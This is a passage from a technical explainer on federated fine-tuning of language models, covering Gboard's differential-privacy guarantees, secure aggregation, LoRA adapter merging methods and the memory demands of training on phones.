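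Each client first limits the size of its update, a step called clipping. The size, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its numbers. If it exceeds a maximum C, the client shrinks the whole update to fit:

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

For example, the update (3, 4) has size 5. If C is 1, the client sends (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and size 1. The coordinator adds the clipped updates, adds random noise to every parameter and divides by n, which here is the number of clients in the cohort:

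average = (Δ′₁ + Δ′₂ + … + Δ′ₙ + noise) / n

The typical size of the noise on each parameter is zC, where z is a number the company chooses. A larger z gives more privacy. Averaging over n clients shrinks the noise to zC/n. If C is 1 and z is 7, the noise in the average is 0.007 with 1,000 clients and 0.0007 with 10,000.

One client can change the average by at most C/n, which shrinks just as quickly, so the noise hides each client equally well in a larger cohort. But the part of the update that the clients have in common, which is what the model needs to learn, does not shrink as the cohort grows. With a larger cohort, a company can therefore get a more accurate model with the same privacy, or increase z to get more privacy with the same accuracy.

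Google chose larger cohorts to get more privacy. Xu and colleagues compared cohorts of 500 phones, with the noise multiplier z set to 0.54, and cohorts of 6,500, with z set to 7. The noise in the average was almost the same, and so was the accuracy of the finished models. The larger cohorts required 13 times as many phones in each round, but the noise hid each phone's contribution 13 times better.

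Larger models make this harder. The coordinator adds noise to every parameter, so the overall size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while C still limits the size of the whole update. A model with 100 times as many parameters gets ten times as much noise overall. Small adapters reduce this problem, though noise affects them in other ways.

If C is too small, clipping discards useful information, and if it is too large, the coordinator adds more noise than necessary. Google tried adjusting C automatically during training, but a German-language model trained this way made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. A fixed value worked about as well and was more reliable with large cohorts.

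### What epsilon and delta mean

Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), describe the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one user's data, let M be the training procedure and let S be any set of possible outcomes. The guarantee is:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Including someone's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose that without your data, training would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that suggests your street address. Your data can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million if ε is 1, or about 2.2% if ε is 10. Google uses a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, which makes almost no difference here.

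Xu and Zhang describe an ε of 1 as a strong guarantee and 10 as a reasonable one. As the example shows, the bound at 10 is mathematically loose, but it describes the worst case, and attempts to extract data from trained models suggest that they reveal less than the bound allows. In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) add that even a large ε protects users much better in practice than training with no such bound.

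### Why phones needed a different method

Earlier methods relied on choosing the training data at random. If the coordinator picks 1,000 of a million users at random for each round, an observer cannot tell whether a particular user took part. This uncertainty provides privacy, so in principle the coordinator needs only a thousandth as much noise for the same guarantee.

But the coordinator can choose only among available phones, so it cannot draw a truly random sample. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) gives the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The coordinator has to wait or use all of them, and if it uses all of them, the selection is not random. Google had begun training models with clipping and noise on phones in 2020, but for this reason could not give a meaningful formal guarantee.

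Kairouz and colleagues solved this with DP-FTRL, which works whatever order the data arrive in. Because the current model depends on the running total of all the updates so far, the coordinator can add noise in one round and subtract some of it in a later one. Each round's update is still noisy, but much of the noise cancels in the total.

The original version does this by keeping noisy subtotals for blocks of rounds. To find the total after seven rounds, for example, it adds the subtotals for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so the total contains three amounts of noise instead of seven. In a run of 2,000 rounds, no total contains more than ten. Each update enters about a dozen subtotals, so the coordinator must add more noise to each subtotal, but the totals are still much less noisy overall.

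The privacy guarantee then depends on how often each phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. Each phone can enforce a minimum gap itself by recording which models it has helped train and waiting a set time before making itself available again. The number of available phones limits how long that gap can be. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, the coordinator runs out of phones that haven't yet taken part after about 153 rounds. Models for languages with few users therefore tend to have weaker guarantees.

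### The guarantees Google has achieved

In 2022 Google announced a Gboard model for Spanish in Spain, with an ε of 8.9. McMahan and Thakurta believed it was the first neural network in a real product to be trained directly on user data with a formal privacy guarantee. Google later reduced ε to 5.37, largely by making phones wait longer between contributions, and then to 3.42 with a better way of cancelling noise, without adding phones to each round.

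By February 2024, Google had launched at least thirty Gboard models with these guarantees. Their ε values ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, all with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The Brazilian model that used more than 12,000 phones per round and a Spanish model for Latin America shared the best value, 0.994. At an ε of 13.69, the one-in-a-million outcome in the earlier example could in theory become 88% likely, so the weakest guarantee in this range means little on its own.

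McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, tested another noise-cancelling method on four Gboard models. For two of them, they also tried cohorts about twice as large, with noise scaled to match. The table shows the resulting values of ε.

| Language and country | Estimated phones available | Earlier method | New method | New method, larger cohort |
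|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Indonesian, Indonesia | 8.9 million | 9.29 | 3.93 | Not tested |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 4.82 | 3.46 | Not tested |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 11.27 | 10.19 | 8.19 |

For each language, next-word prediction accuracy varied by no more than 0.2 percentage points. In Brazil, the larger cohort required some phones to take part twice instead of once, but the extra noise more than offset this. In Portugal, part of the improvement with the larger cohort came from stopping after 320 rounds instead of 430.

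Stronger privacy reduces accuracy when a company cannot add more phones. In a simulation using posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, the most accurate method predicted 24.9% of words correctly with an ε of 8 and 23.2% with a stricter ε of 2.

Google's guarantees protect users against people who obtain the model, not against Google. Its server adds the noise, so without secure aggregation it receives each phone's original update. Apple has each phone add noise before uploading, so users don't have to trust the server with the original update, but the noise then has to hide each update individually. Suliman and Leith found that such noise did little to stop their attack unless there was enough to substantially damage the model.

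### Google's one-message protocol

In May 2026 Google announced a form of secure aggregation that needs only one message from most phones. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that Google's two earlier protocols had limited use because phones had to stay online through several message exchanges. The 2017 protocol requires four exchanges, or five if it includes the signed list of phones that reported.

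In the new protocol, a phone encrypts its contribution, uploads it and can then disconnect. The server can add the encrypted contributions without decrypting them, which also combines their keys into one that unlocks only the total. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to unlock the total, and the server sees it only after noise has been added for differential privacy. A phone serves on a committee only occasionally, when it is available. The server also runs the protocol inside a trusted execution environment. An attacker who broke the hardware's protection would still find only encrypted contributions.

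Google announced the protocol for analytics, not for training models. Its first use is in SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content. Google wants to measure how often SafetyCore's classifiers are right without seeing what they flagged.

Analytics of this kind needs much less data from each phone than training does. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes Willow, a similar protocol from 2025 in which the server stores about 1.5 kilobytes per client. An uncompressed update to Gboard's largest model is more than 17,000 times as large. In Willow, the committee's work also grows in proportion to the number of clients. *WillowFold* largely removes this problem, and in the paper's test the committee could check a total from eight million clients in under a second. In *OPA* (2024), even the committee members send only one message per total.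 These designs make it easier to include more phones, but none of the results shows that one-message aggregation is practical for updates with millions of parameters.

### What operators and auditors can still check

A company that uses secure aggregation cannot inspect individual updates, which makes it easier for malicious clients to hide. The 2017 protocol does not check whether the updates are sensible. Bonawitz and colleagues expected to notice an obviously corrupted total and repeat the round with other clients, but a client that doubled its values might escape detection. According to *SAFELearning* (2021), testing the resulting model may not reveal a bad update either, partly because the server may lack suitable test data.

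The training data are just as hard to check. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, a 2025 guide from the Spanish and EU data protection authorities, notes that nobody can compare the data on different devices or assess them as a whole. It also advises companies to judge case by case whether updates count as personal data, so keeping the raw data on phones does not by itself exempt a company from data protection law.

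An outside auditor would face the same limits as the company. The auditor could read the training program, check the privacy settings and test the shared model after any round, because the coordinator has a complete copy of each version. If the model began to behave badly, these tests might show in which round the change appeared, but not which phones caused it. Because clipping and noise limit what any one phone can do, a large change is more likely to come from many phones at once, or from the company's choice of starting model and training program.

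## How are language-model adapters trained and merged across devices?

The simplest way to fine-tune a language model across devices is to apply federated averaging to LoRA adapters. In each round, clients train and upload only the adapter matrices, B and A, and the coordinator averages the Bs and the As separately. Researchers often call this method FedIT, after an early system that used it.

How much traffic this saves depends on the adapter's rank. *Heterogeneous LoRA for Federated Fine-tuning of On-Device Foundation Models* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives calculated adapter sizes for two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 language model. At rank 5, the adapter had 0.11% as many parameters as the model, and at rank 200 it had 4.19%. A higher rank lets the adapter make more complex changes to the model but requires more memory and a larger upload.

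### The averaging error

The adapter changes the model through the product BA, and averaging B and A separately does not give the average of the products. Suppose B and A are single numbers. One client finishes with B = 1 and A = 1, and another with B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so each client's adapter raises the weight by 1. But B and A each average to 0, so the merged adapter leaves the weight unchanged.

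Multiplying out the averages shows where the error comes from:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The first two terms are the clients' own updates, at half the weight they should have. The last two combine one client's B with the other's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls such pairs "chimeric" because the two halves were trained on different data and the pair matches no client's adapter. In the example, each cross term is −1, so together they cancel the clients' updates.

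With ten clients, 90 of the 100 terms are cross terms. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FLoRA*, argue that as clients are added, these terms become much larger than the real update. That overstates the problem when all clients start the round from the same adapter, because the cross terms then contain much that the clients have in common. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, separate the shared starting point from what each client changes. If a client changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA, the two ways of averaging give:

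average of the products = BA + avg(ΔB)·A + B·avg(ΔA) + avg(ΔB·ΔA)

product of the averages = BA + avg(ΔB)·A + B·avg(ΔA) + avg(ΔB)·avg(ΔA)

Averaging the clients' values of B and A separately can give a different result from averaging their products. Suppose both clients start with B = 1 and A = 1, then one raises both numbers by 0.1 while the other lowers both by 0.1. Their products are 1.21 and 0.81, which average 1.01, but the product of the averages is 1, so the error is 0.01. If the changes are 0.5 instead, the products are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25, so changes five times as large produce an error of 0.25, which is 25 times as large.

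The error therefore tends to grow when clients take more local steps or have more dissimilar data, the same conditions that cause client drift. This is a problem for phones, because federated averaging relies on many local steps per upload to keep communication practical.

### Training only part of the adapter

The simplest remedy is to freeze one of the two matrices. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes FFA-LoRA, in which all clients share a fixed random A and train only B. Averaging the B matrices then gives the exact average of the clients' updates, because ½(B₁ + B₂)A equals ½(B₁A + B₂A). Each client also uploads half as much data, since it sends only B.

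Freezing A makes the adapter less flexible. At rank 8, a frozen A passes on only eight fixed combinations of the layer's inputs, chosen at random before training, and B can only learn how to use those eight. Other methods eventually train both matrices, but only one per layer in each round. RoLoRA trains B in one round and A in the next, while AS-LoRA, the method in *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026), chooses separately for each layer which matrix to train.

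Ma and colleagues' CFLoRA method trains parts of A and B at once. A rank-r adapter is a sum of r pieces, often called channels, each of which is one column of B multiplied by one row of A. In each round, the coordinator chooses for each channel whether all clients will train its column or its row. No channel's column and row both change in the same round, so ΔB·ΔA is zero and averaging is exact. For a square weight matrix, the upload is half the usual size, though clients still download the whole adapter.

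Ma and colleagues got the best results by training the column of B 90% of the time. Raising this to 100%, which amounts to freezing A, lowered average accuracy on a set of language tasks from 79.7% to 75.3%, so even a small amount of training on A helped considerably.

### Stacking the adapters

FLoRA keeps both matrices trainable and stacks them instead of averaging them. The coordinator multiplies each client's A matrix by that client's weight, then stacks the A matrices on top of each other and places the B matrices side by side. Multiplying the combined B by the combined A gives exactly the weighted average of the clients' products. In the earlier example, the combined B is (1, −1) and the combined A is (½, −½), so the product is ½ + ½ = 1, which is the correct average.

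The stacked adapter's rank is the sum of the clients' ranks, so the adapter that the coordinator sends back grows with each added client. Wang and colleagues regard the extra traffic as negligible because clients must download the whole base model at the start anyway and the experiments needed only one to three rounds. That is reasonable for the ten clients they tested, but not for a large cohort of phones. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix and clients of rank 8, the stack is as large as the full matrix with 128 clients. With 1,000 clients it is almost eight times as large, so the coordinator would do better to send the full matrix.

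FLoRA clients also add the stacked update to their base weights and start each round with a fresh adapter. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (2026) treats this restart as a separate error because the new adapter retains nothing from the previous one. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) finds that the restart slows training.

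### Averaging the products and splitting them again

A third approach is to multiply out each client's BA, average the resulting full-size matrices, and split the average into a new B and A. *Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models under Heterogeneous Tasks and Client Resources* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents FlexLoRA, which does this. It splits the average using singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size. Keeping the r largest gives the rank-r matrix closest to the average.

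The average is exact, but splitting it loses part of the update. According to *FedFit* (2026), the average of K adapters of rank r can have a rank of up to K times r, and the coordinator keeps only r of those channels. The loss can be small. In *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026), the channels kept by the coordinator held an average of 94.6% of the update's energy, a measure of its overall size. But that study tested an image model, and it had only four groups of patients, so the average had at most four times as many channels as the coordinator kept. With thousands of phones, the split could lose far more.

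The coordinator also has to decompose a full-size matrix for every adapted layer in every round. Two methods avoid this by working with the small factors throughout. *FraQ* (2026) starts from stacked adapters, as FLoRA does, and compresses the stack before sending it out. *RBLA+* (Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) extracts compact adapters from separately averaged factors, so its result still contains the averaging error.

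### Newer corrections

Several recent methods keep plain averaging and correct the error it introduces. FedEx-LoRA calculates the error and adds it to the base weights, so clients must download a correction of much higher rank than the adapter. *FedFit* alternates between phases where averaging is exact and phases where clients train everything and the coordinator corrects the error.

Nguyen and colleagues instead change the weights in the average. Their coordinator chooses one set of weights for the B matrices and another for the A matrices so that the product of the two weighted sums is as close as possible to the average of the products. In the earlier example, weights of ½ and −½ for both would give 1 × 1 = 1, the right answer. The clients send and receive no more data than in plain averaging. With large matrices, however, two short lists of weights can generally only approximate the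 right answer.

*FedSmoothLoRA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the coordinator's adapter overwrites what a client learned in the previous round, making the training loss jump up and down between rounds. Each client instead keeps its old adapter and uses it, along with a gradient computed on a small batch of local data, to choose a better starting point. This suits hospitals better than phones, because it requires extra decompositions on the client and a phone that takes part only once has no old adapter to use.

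Secure aggregation rules out several of these methods for phones because it reveals only the sum of the uploads to the coordinator. Plain averaging, freezing, taking turns and CFLoRA need only sums, but stacking, FlexLoRA and the reweighted average need each client's B and A separately. Clients could compute BA themselves and have the protocol sum the products, but each upload would then be as large as the full weight matrix, which is 8.4 megabytes instead of 66 kilobytes in the rank-8 example. A company that wants an exact average, small uploads and secure aggregation is largely limited to methods that train part of the adapter at a time.

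### Clients with different ranks

Phones differ in memory, so if every client has to use the same adapter rank, the phone with the least memory limits the rank for all of them. Allowing different ranks means the coordinator has to combine matrices of different sizes.

Cho and colleagues' method, HetLoRA, combines adapters of different ranks by truncating and padding them. The coordinator keeps an adapter at the highest rank and sends each client the adapter's first channels, up to the number that client can train. A client drops its last channels if they contribute little. The coordinator then fills the missing channels in each upload with zeros and averages the uploads, giving more weight to clients whose matrix product BA is larger.

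Without that last step, the zeros would severely weaken channels that only a few clients train. If one client in ten trains a particular channel, equal averaging divides both its column of B and its row of A by ten, so their product shrinks a hundredfold. Wang and colleagues tested simple zero-padding with ranks from 4 to 64. In one case, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 8% on a multiple-choice test, compared with 29% when all ranks were equal. RBLA, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, averages each channel over only the clients that trained it.

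Truncation can discard important channels, because the same product BA can come from many different pairs of matrices and the first channels aren't necessarily the most important. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the channels by size before truncating. This raised accuracy over RBLA by up to 41 percentage points on a standard image-recognition dataset.

Stacking and FlexLoRA can both merge adapters of different ranks, because a stack can contain adapters of any size and the full-size products that FlexLoRA averages all have the same dimensions. After averaging, FlexLoRA gives each client as many of the largest channels as its rank allows.

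HetLoRA and FlexLoRA are based on opposite views of the cross terms. Cho and colleagues argue that multiplying out BA first "loses information on the cross-relation across clients". In their tests this approach did very badly, with a perplexity of 324 on a chat task, against 54 for HetLoRA. Bai and colleagues found that FlexLoRA beat HetLoRA in every setting they tried, though often by less than one point.

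Bai and colleagues' approach has the stronger theoretical basis, since averaging the products gives the same result as federated averaging would if clients could train the whole matrix. Cho and colleagues' result may be due more to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data. They had only 100 chat users, and plain averaging at rank 50 did almost as badly, with a perplexity of 308, compared with 81 at rank 5. Bai and colleagues had far more varied data and found that higher ranks helped.

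All these tests assign ranks to clients regardless of their data. But as Cho and colleagues acknowledge, people with more money may have both better phones and different data, so high-rank clients could pull the model toward the needs of wealthier users.

### Why privacy noise can hurt adapters more

Adapters have few parameters, which reduces the total noise that differential privacy requires. But if both matrices carry noise, multiplying them compounds it. With ξ for the noise, Sun and colleagues write the result as:

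(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B·A + B·ξ_A + ξ_B·ξ_A

If B is 2, A is 3 and each receives noise of 0.5, the product is 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75 instead of 6. The error of 2.75 consists of 1.5 from the noise in B, 1 from the noise in A, and 0.25 from the product of the two noises. Doubling the noise doubles the first two amounts but quadruples the third, so the third makes up a larger share of the error as the noise grows.

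Sun and colleagues simulated this for a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8. Training the adapter produced about three times as much noise as training the full matrix would, under a guarantee with an ε of 6 over 1,000 rounds of ten local steps. This guarantee protects only individual training examples, so it is weaker than an ε of 6 in Google's system. Freezing A leaves one noise term, ξ_B·A, which grows in proportion to the noise.

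Their argument assumes that each client adds noise before uploading, as in Apple's system. When the server adds noise to the combined update, as in Google's system, the average contains much less noise. In the earlier example with 10,000 clients, multiplying two such amounts of noise gives only about 0.0000005. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) tested adapters with noise added by the server, on Reddit posts and on images. Ordinary LoRA was more accurate than LoRA with a frozen A, and adding noise for privacy reduced accuracy much less with all the adapter methods than with full-model training. Freezing A therefore makes most sense when users do not trust the server with their updates.

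Freezing A, as FFA-LoRA does, may not be enough to control privacy noise. *DEeR* (2024) argues that FFA-LoRA neglects the noise terms that involve only one noisy matrix. In a test with 12 clients and endoscopy images, these terms grew throughout training, and grew faster under stricter privacy. However, the test trained both matrices, so it does not show how fast the noise would grow with A frozen. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) adds that training both matrices together under privacy noise makes their gradients interfere with each other. Its method alternates between training B and training A on each client, and outperformed earlier private methods on several tasks.

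### Leaving most of the model on a server

All the methods so far require each client to hold the entire base model and run the backward pass through it. *HSplitLoRA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 20 gigabytes of graphics memory even with adapters. Split training avoids this by giving each client only the first few layers.

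In *SplitLoRA*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) divide the model's layers between each client and a server. The client runs a batch of its data through its layers and sends the resulting activations and the correct answers to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, calculates the loss, updates its own adapters and sends back the gradient for the activations. The client uses this gradient to finish the backward pass and update its adapters. Every so often, a second server averages the clients' adapters. *HSplitLoRA* lets each device have its own split point and adapter rank, and combines the adapters by stacking them.

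The client and server have to exchange data at every training step instead of once per round. A Llama model with seven billion parameters represents each token with 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. The average phone in Google's 2018 keyboard trial trained on about 400 sentences. At ten tokens per sentence, one pass over them would transfer about 33 megabytes in each direction. Wi-Fi can handle that, but the phone has to stay connected throughout. In *HSplitLoRA*'s tests, when half the devices could not finish their training, two language models took about 40% longer to train and ended up slightly less accurate.

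Privacy is a more serious obstacle. In next-word training, the correct answers are the user's own words, so a client that sends the answers to the server gives it the text that federated learning is supposed to keep on the device. *SplitLoRA* warns that a malicious server could also reconstruct the data from the activations if it had the client's layers, and recommends that different parties run the two servers. Split training also moves most of the arithmetic back to a server, so it is a poor example of training outside a data center.

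### How good are the resulting adapters?

Few experiments compare federated adapters with both training on each client alone and ordinary training on all the data in one place. Wang and colleagues made both comparisons when they tested FLoRA. They fine-tuned TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama (seven billion) on public instruction and chat datasets. Ten clients held different kinds of data and trained for one to three rounds at rank 16.

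The table shows some of the results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored here on 1,444 questions. In MT-bench, GPT-4 grades the model's answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

| Model, training data and test | All data in one place | Plain averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Dolly, MMLU | 35.9% | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama, Wizard, MMLU | 31.7% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
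| Llama, Wizard, MT-bench | 4.38 | 3.07 | 4.21 |
| Llama, ShareGPT, MT-bench | 3.99 | 3.73 | 3.93 |
| TinyLlama, Dolly, MMLU | 28.0% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| TinyLlama, Wizard, MMLU | 29.1% | 42.5% | 43.9% |

On MT-bench, Llama trained with stacking scored close to Llama trained on all the data in one place. The shared model also beat every model a client had trained alone, except one client's TinyLlama model, which scored slightly higher.

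The MMLU results are harder to trust. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model that scored 16% probably failed to answer in the expected form. It is also odd that the smaller model scored highest, and that federated training beat training on all the data by almost 15 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller local datasets may reduce overfitting. But they used the same settings for federated and centralised training, and the centralised run might have scored higher with settings chosen for it.

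Ma and colleagues compared the merging methods on RoBERTa, a model with only 125 million parameters. They divided language-understanding tasks unevenly among 25 simulated clients, ten of which trained in each round. The table shows average accuracy over four runs.

| Method | All clients at the same rank | Clients at different ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 67.2% |
| Alternating B and A between rounds (RoLoRA) | 75.5% | 67.3% |
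| Stacking (FLoRA) | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Training part of each matrix (CFLoRA) | 79.7% | 79.6% |

When all clients had the same rank, plain averaging beat both older exact methods, so the averaging error did less harm than the restrictions those methods impose to remove it. Bai and colleagues likewise found almost identical loss curves for FlexLoRA and plain averaging when every client used rank 8. Plain averaging lost almost ten points when ranks differed across phones, so the error seems serious in that case and only a modest problem when all phones use the same rank.

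Bai and colleagues came closest to the scale of a phone application. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model across more than 1,600 simulated clients, each with a different language task. They tested it on clients that had not taken part in training, scoring from 0 to 100 how closely its text matched a reference answer. Plain averaging at a single low rank scored 61.3, and FlexLoRA with mixed ranks scored 61.3 to 62.2, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. In a separate test, drawing from a pool of 100 clients instead of 10 improved results on unseen clients, even though only ten trained in each round.

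Adapters can also perform much worse than full fine-tuning. In Cho and colleagues' chat test, with five clients per round, full federated fine-tuning of the smaller PaLM 2 model reached a perplexity of 33, compared with 54 for HetLoRA. The two methods were almost equal at summarizing Reddit posts by 298 users. A phone that could not train the full model would need an adapter anyway, but the chat result suggests that saving memory and traffic sometimes makes the model worse.

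None of these results came from phones. Wang and colleagues ran their clients on a server with four graphics cards, the tests in *SplitLoRA* were simulations, and Cho and colleagues used text from real people but did not train on those people's devices. Simulated clients do not run out of battery or lose their connection unless the researchers program them to. The experiments also used only five or ten clients per round, which is enough to compare merging methods, but Google needed 6,500 phones per round to get useful privacy guarantees for much smaller models.

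## What does fine-tuning a language model demand of one phone?

Memory is usually the first obstacle. Even with an adapter, training a language model on a phone can take several times as much memory as running it, and the operating system and other apps already use part of the phone's memory. Software can greatly reduce the memory needed, mostly by doing extra computation, but that takes time and energy, which are also limited on a phone.

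### Why training needs more memory than running

*MobiLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many gigabytes of memory OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, needs to process 16 sequences of 256 tokens at once.

| Task | Weights | Activations | Gradients and optimizer state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 2.5 | 1.9 | None | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 2.5 | 12.0 | 0.07 | 14.6 |
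| Fine-tuning all parameters | 2.5 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 20.9 |

LoRA trained only about 12 million parameters, so gradients and optimizer state took up almost no memory. Activation memory grew slightly because the adapters produce some activations of their own, and it made up 82% of the total. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory might run the model on this batch, but training would need almost twice that much.

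The activations remain because the adapter's gradients depend on them. Suppose a layer receives an input x and computes y = Wx + BAx. Let g be the gradient for y, which arrives from the layer above. With ᵀ for swapping a matrix's rows and columns, the backward pass computes:

gradient for A = Bᵀ · g · xᵀ

gradient for x = Wᵀ · g + Aᵀ · Bᵀ · g

The first line contains x, so the phone has to keep x from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches this layer. If the model represents each token with 2,048 numbers, x has 2,048 numbers per token, however small the adapter is. The second line gives the gradient for the layer below and needs the frozen matrix W. Other steps inside the layer, such as attention, also need their inputs during the backward pass.

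### A budget for one and three billion parameters

Activation memory grows with the number of tokens, the number of layers and the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). OPT-1.3B has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, so its LoRA activations take about 59 bytes per token, per layer, per unit of width. The table below applies that rate to a one-billion-parameter model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, and to a three-billion-parameter model with 28 layers and a width of 3,072.

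The adapters have 6.5 million and 15 million parameters, the sizes that two Apple researchers tested with models about this large in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025). Each adapter parameter takes 16 bytes: four for the parameter, four for its gradient and eight for the optimizer state.

| Part of the budget | One billion parameters | Three billion parameters |
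|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights at 16 bits | 2.0 GB | 6.0 GB |
| Frozen weights at 4 bits | 0.5 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Adapter, gradients and optimizer state | 0.1 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Activations for eight sequences of 256 tokens | 4.0 GB | 10.5 GB |
| Activations for one sequence of 256 tokens | 0.5 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Total with 16-bit weights and eight sequences | 6.1 GB | 16.7 GB |
| Total with 4-bit weights and one sequence | 1.1 GB | 3.0 GB |

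The frozen weights can use 4 bits each because training never changes them, while the adapter needs higher precision. These rough estimates leave out the scores that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary.

In other settings, weights can take up most of the memory. In *Beyond End-to-End*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that weights took up 91% of the memory and activations only 7% when they trained adapters in a Llama model with seven billion parameters. Their total of 27.1 gigabytes implies nearly four bytes per weight, about twice as many as Li and colleagues used, and the activations are small enough to suggest a batch of only a few hundred tokens. The larger the batch, therefore, the more there is to gain from saving on activations rather than compressing the weights.

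### Trading computation for memory

*MobileFineTuner* presents software for fine-tuning language models on phones that combines four ways of saving memory:

- Gradient accumulation processes a batch a few sequences at a time, adds up the gradients and changes the adapter once at the end.
- Activation checkpointing keeps the activations at only some layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This takes up to one extra forward pass, or about a third more arithmetic.
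- Memory-efficient attention compares one token at a time with the others, so the phone never has to store a table of every pair.
- Parameter sharding keeps most of the weights in the phone's storage and loads each group when the computation reaches it.

In tests with eight sequences of 256 tokens, an iQOO 15 phone with 16 gigabytes of memory could train all four models without any of these four techniques. On two Huawei phones with 8 gigabytes, every model needed at least memory-efficient attention. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, also needed checkpointing. Gemma 3-270M has about half as many parameters but needed all four techniques.

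Gemma's large vocabulary probably explains this. It has about 262,000 tokens, compared with Qwen's 152,000. During training, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each position. At four bytes per score, the scores for a batch of 2,048 tokens take up 2.1 gigabytes for Gemma and 1.2 gigabytes for Qwen. Song and Tang likewise found that memory use peaked at the final layer and the loss.

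Song and Tang reduced memory use much further on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, which has 8 gigabytes of RAM. They compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits, decompressed only the layer in use, and wrote the checkpointed activations to storage. The table shows their results for one sequence of 256 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Time per sequence | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 3.9 seconds | 0.32 GB |
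| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 9.5 seconds | 0.57 GB |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 18.0 seconds | 0.66 GB |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 28.6 seconds | 1.03 GB |

The three-billion-parameter model used less than a quarter of the 3.0 gigabytes in the budget above, because most of its weights and activations were in storage at any given moment. Decompressing the weights took about a third or more of each forward pass. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, increasing the text length from 256 to 1,024 tokens raised memory from 0.46 to 0.99 gigabytes and time from 9 to 34 seconds.

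Forward-only training estimates gradients by changing the parameters slightly and comparing the losses. This avoids storing activations for a backward pass, but Song and Tang report that it typically needs 10 to 100 times as many steps.

### Training a few layers at a time

Wu and colleagues propose ChainFed, which trains the adapters in only a small window of neighbouring layers at a time. If the window covers six layers, the phone runs the layers below it without keeping their activations, trains the six adapters inside it, and leaves the layers above it out of memory. In the next round the window moves up one layer, so the phone trains five of the same adapters again, along with a new one. When the window reaches the top of the model, it starts again from the bottom.

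A model that stops partway has no final prediction to compare with the right answer. ChainFed therefore connects the model's output layer directly to the top of the window and calculates a local loss there. It also passes the window's result through the adapters of the missing layers, without their large frozen matrices, and calculates a second loss from that. This global loss is a rough guide to how the change would affect the whole model. Training minimises a combination of the two:

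loss = local loss + λ · global loss

Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 or 0.2. Average accuracy on text classification fell by 11 to 14 percentage points without the global loss. Before training, the clients measure how much each layer changes the text's representation, and ChainFed skips the early layers that change it little.

With a six-layer window, ChainFed reduced peak memory by a factor of 4.3 for the seven-billion-parameter Llama model and 4.6 for an eight-billion-parameter one. The smaller model would then need about 6.3 gigabytes, most of the memory in an 8-gigabyte phone, although storing its weights at lower precision should reduce that.

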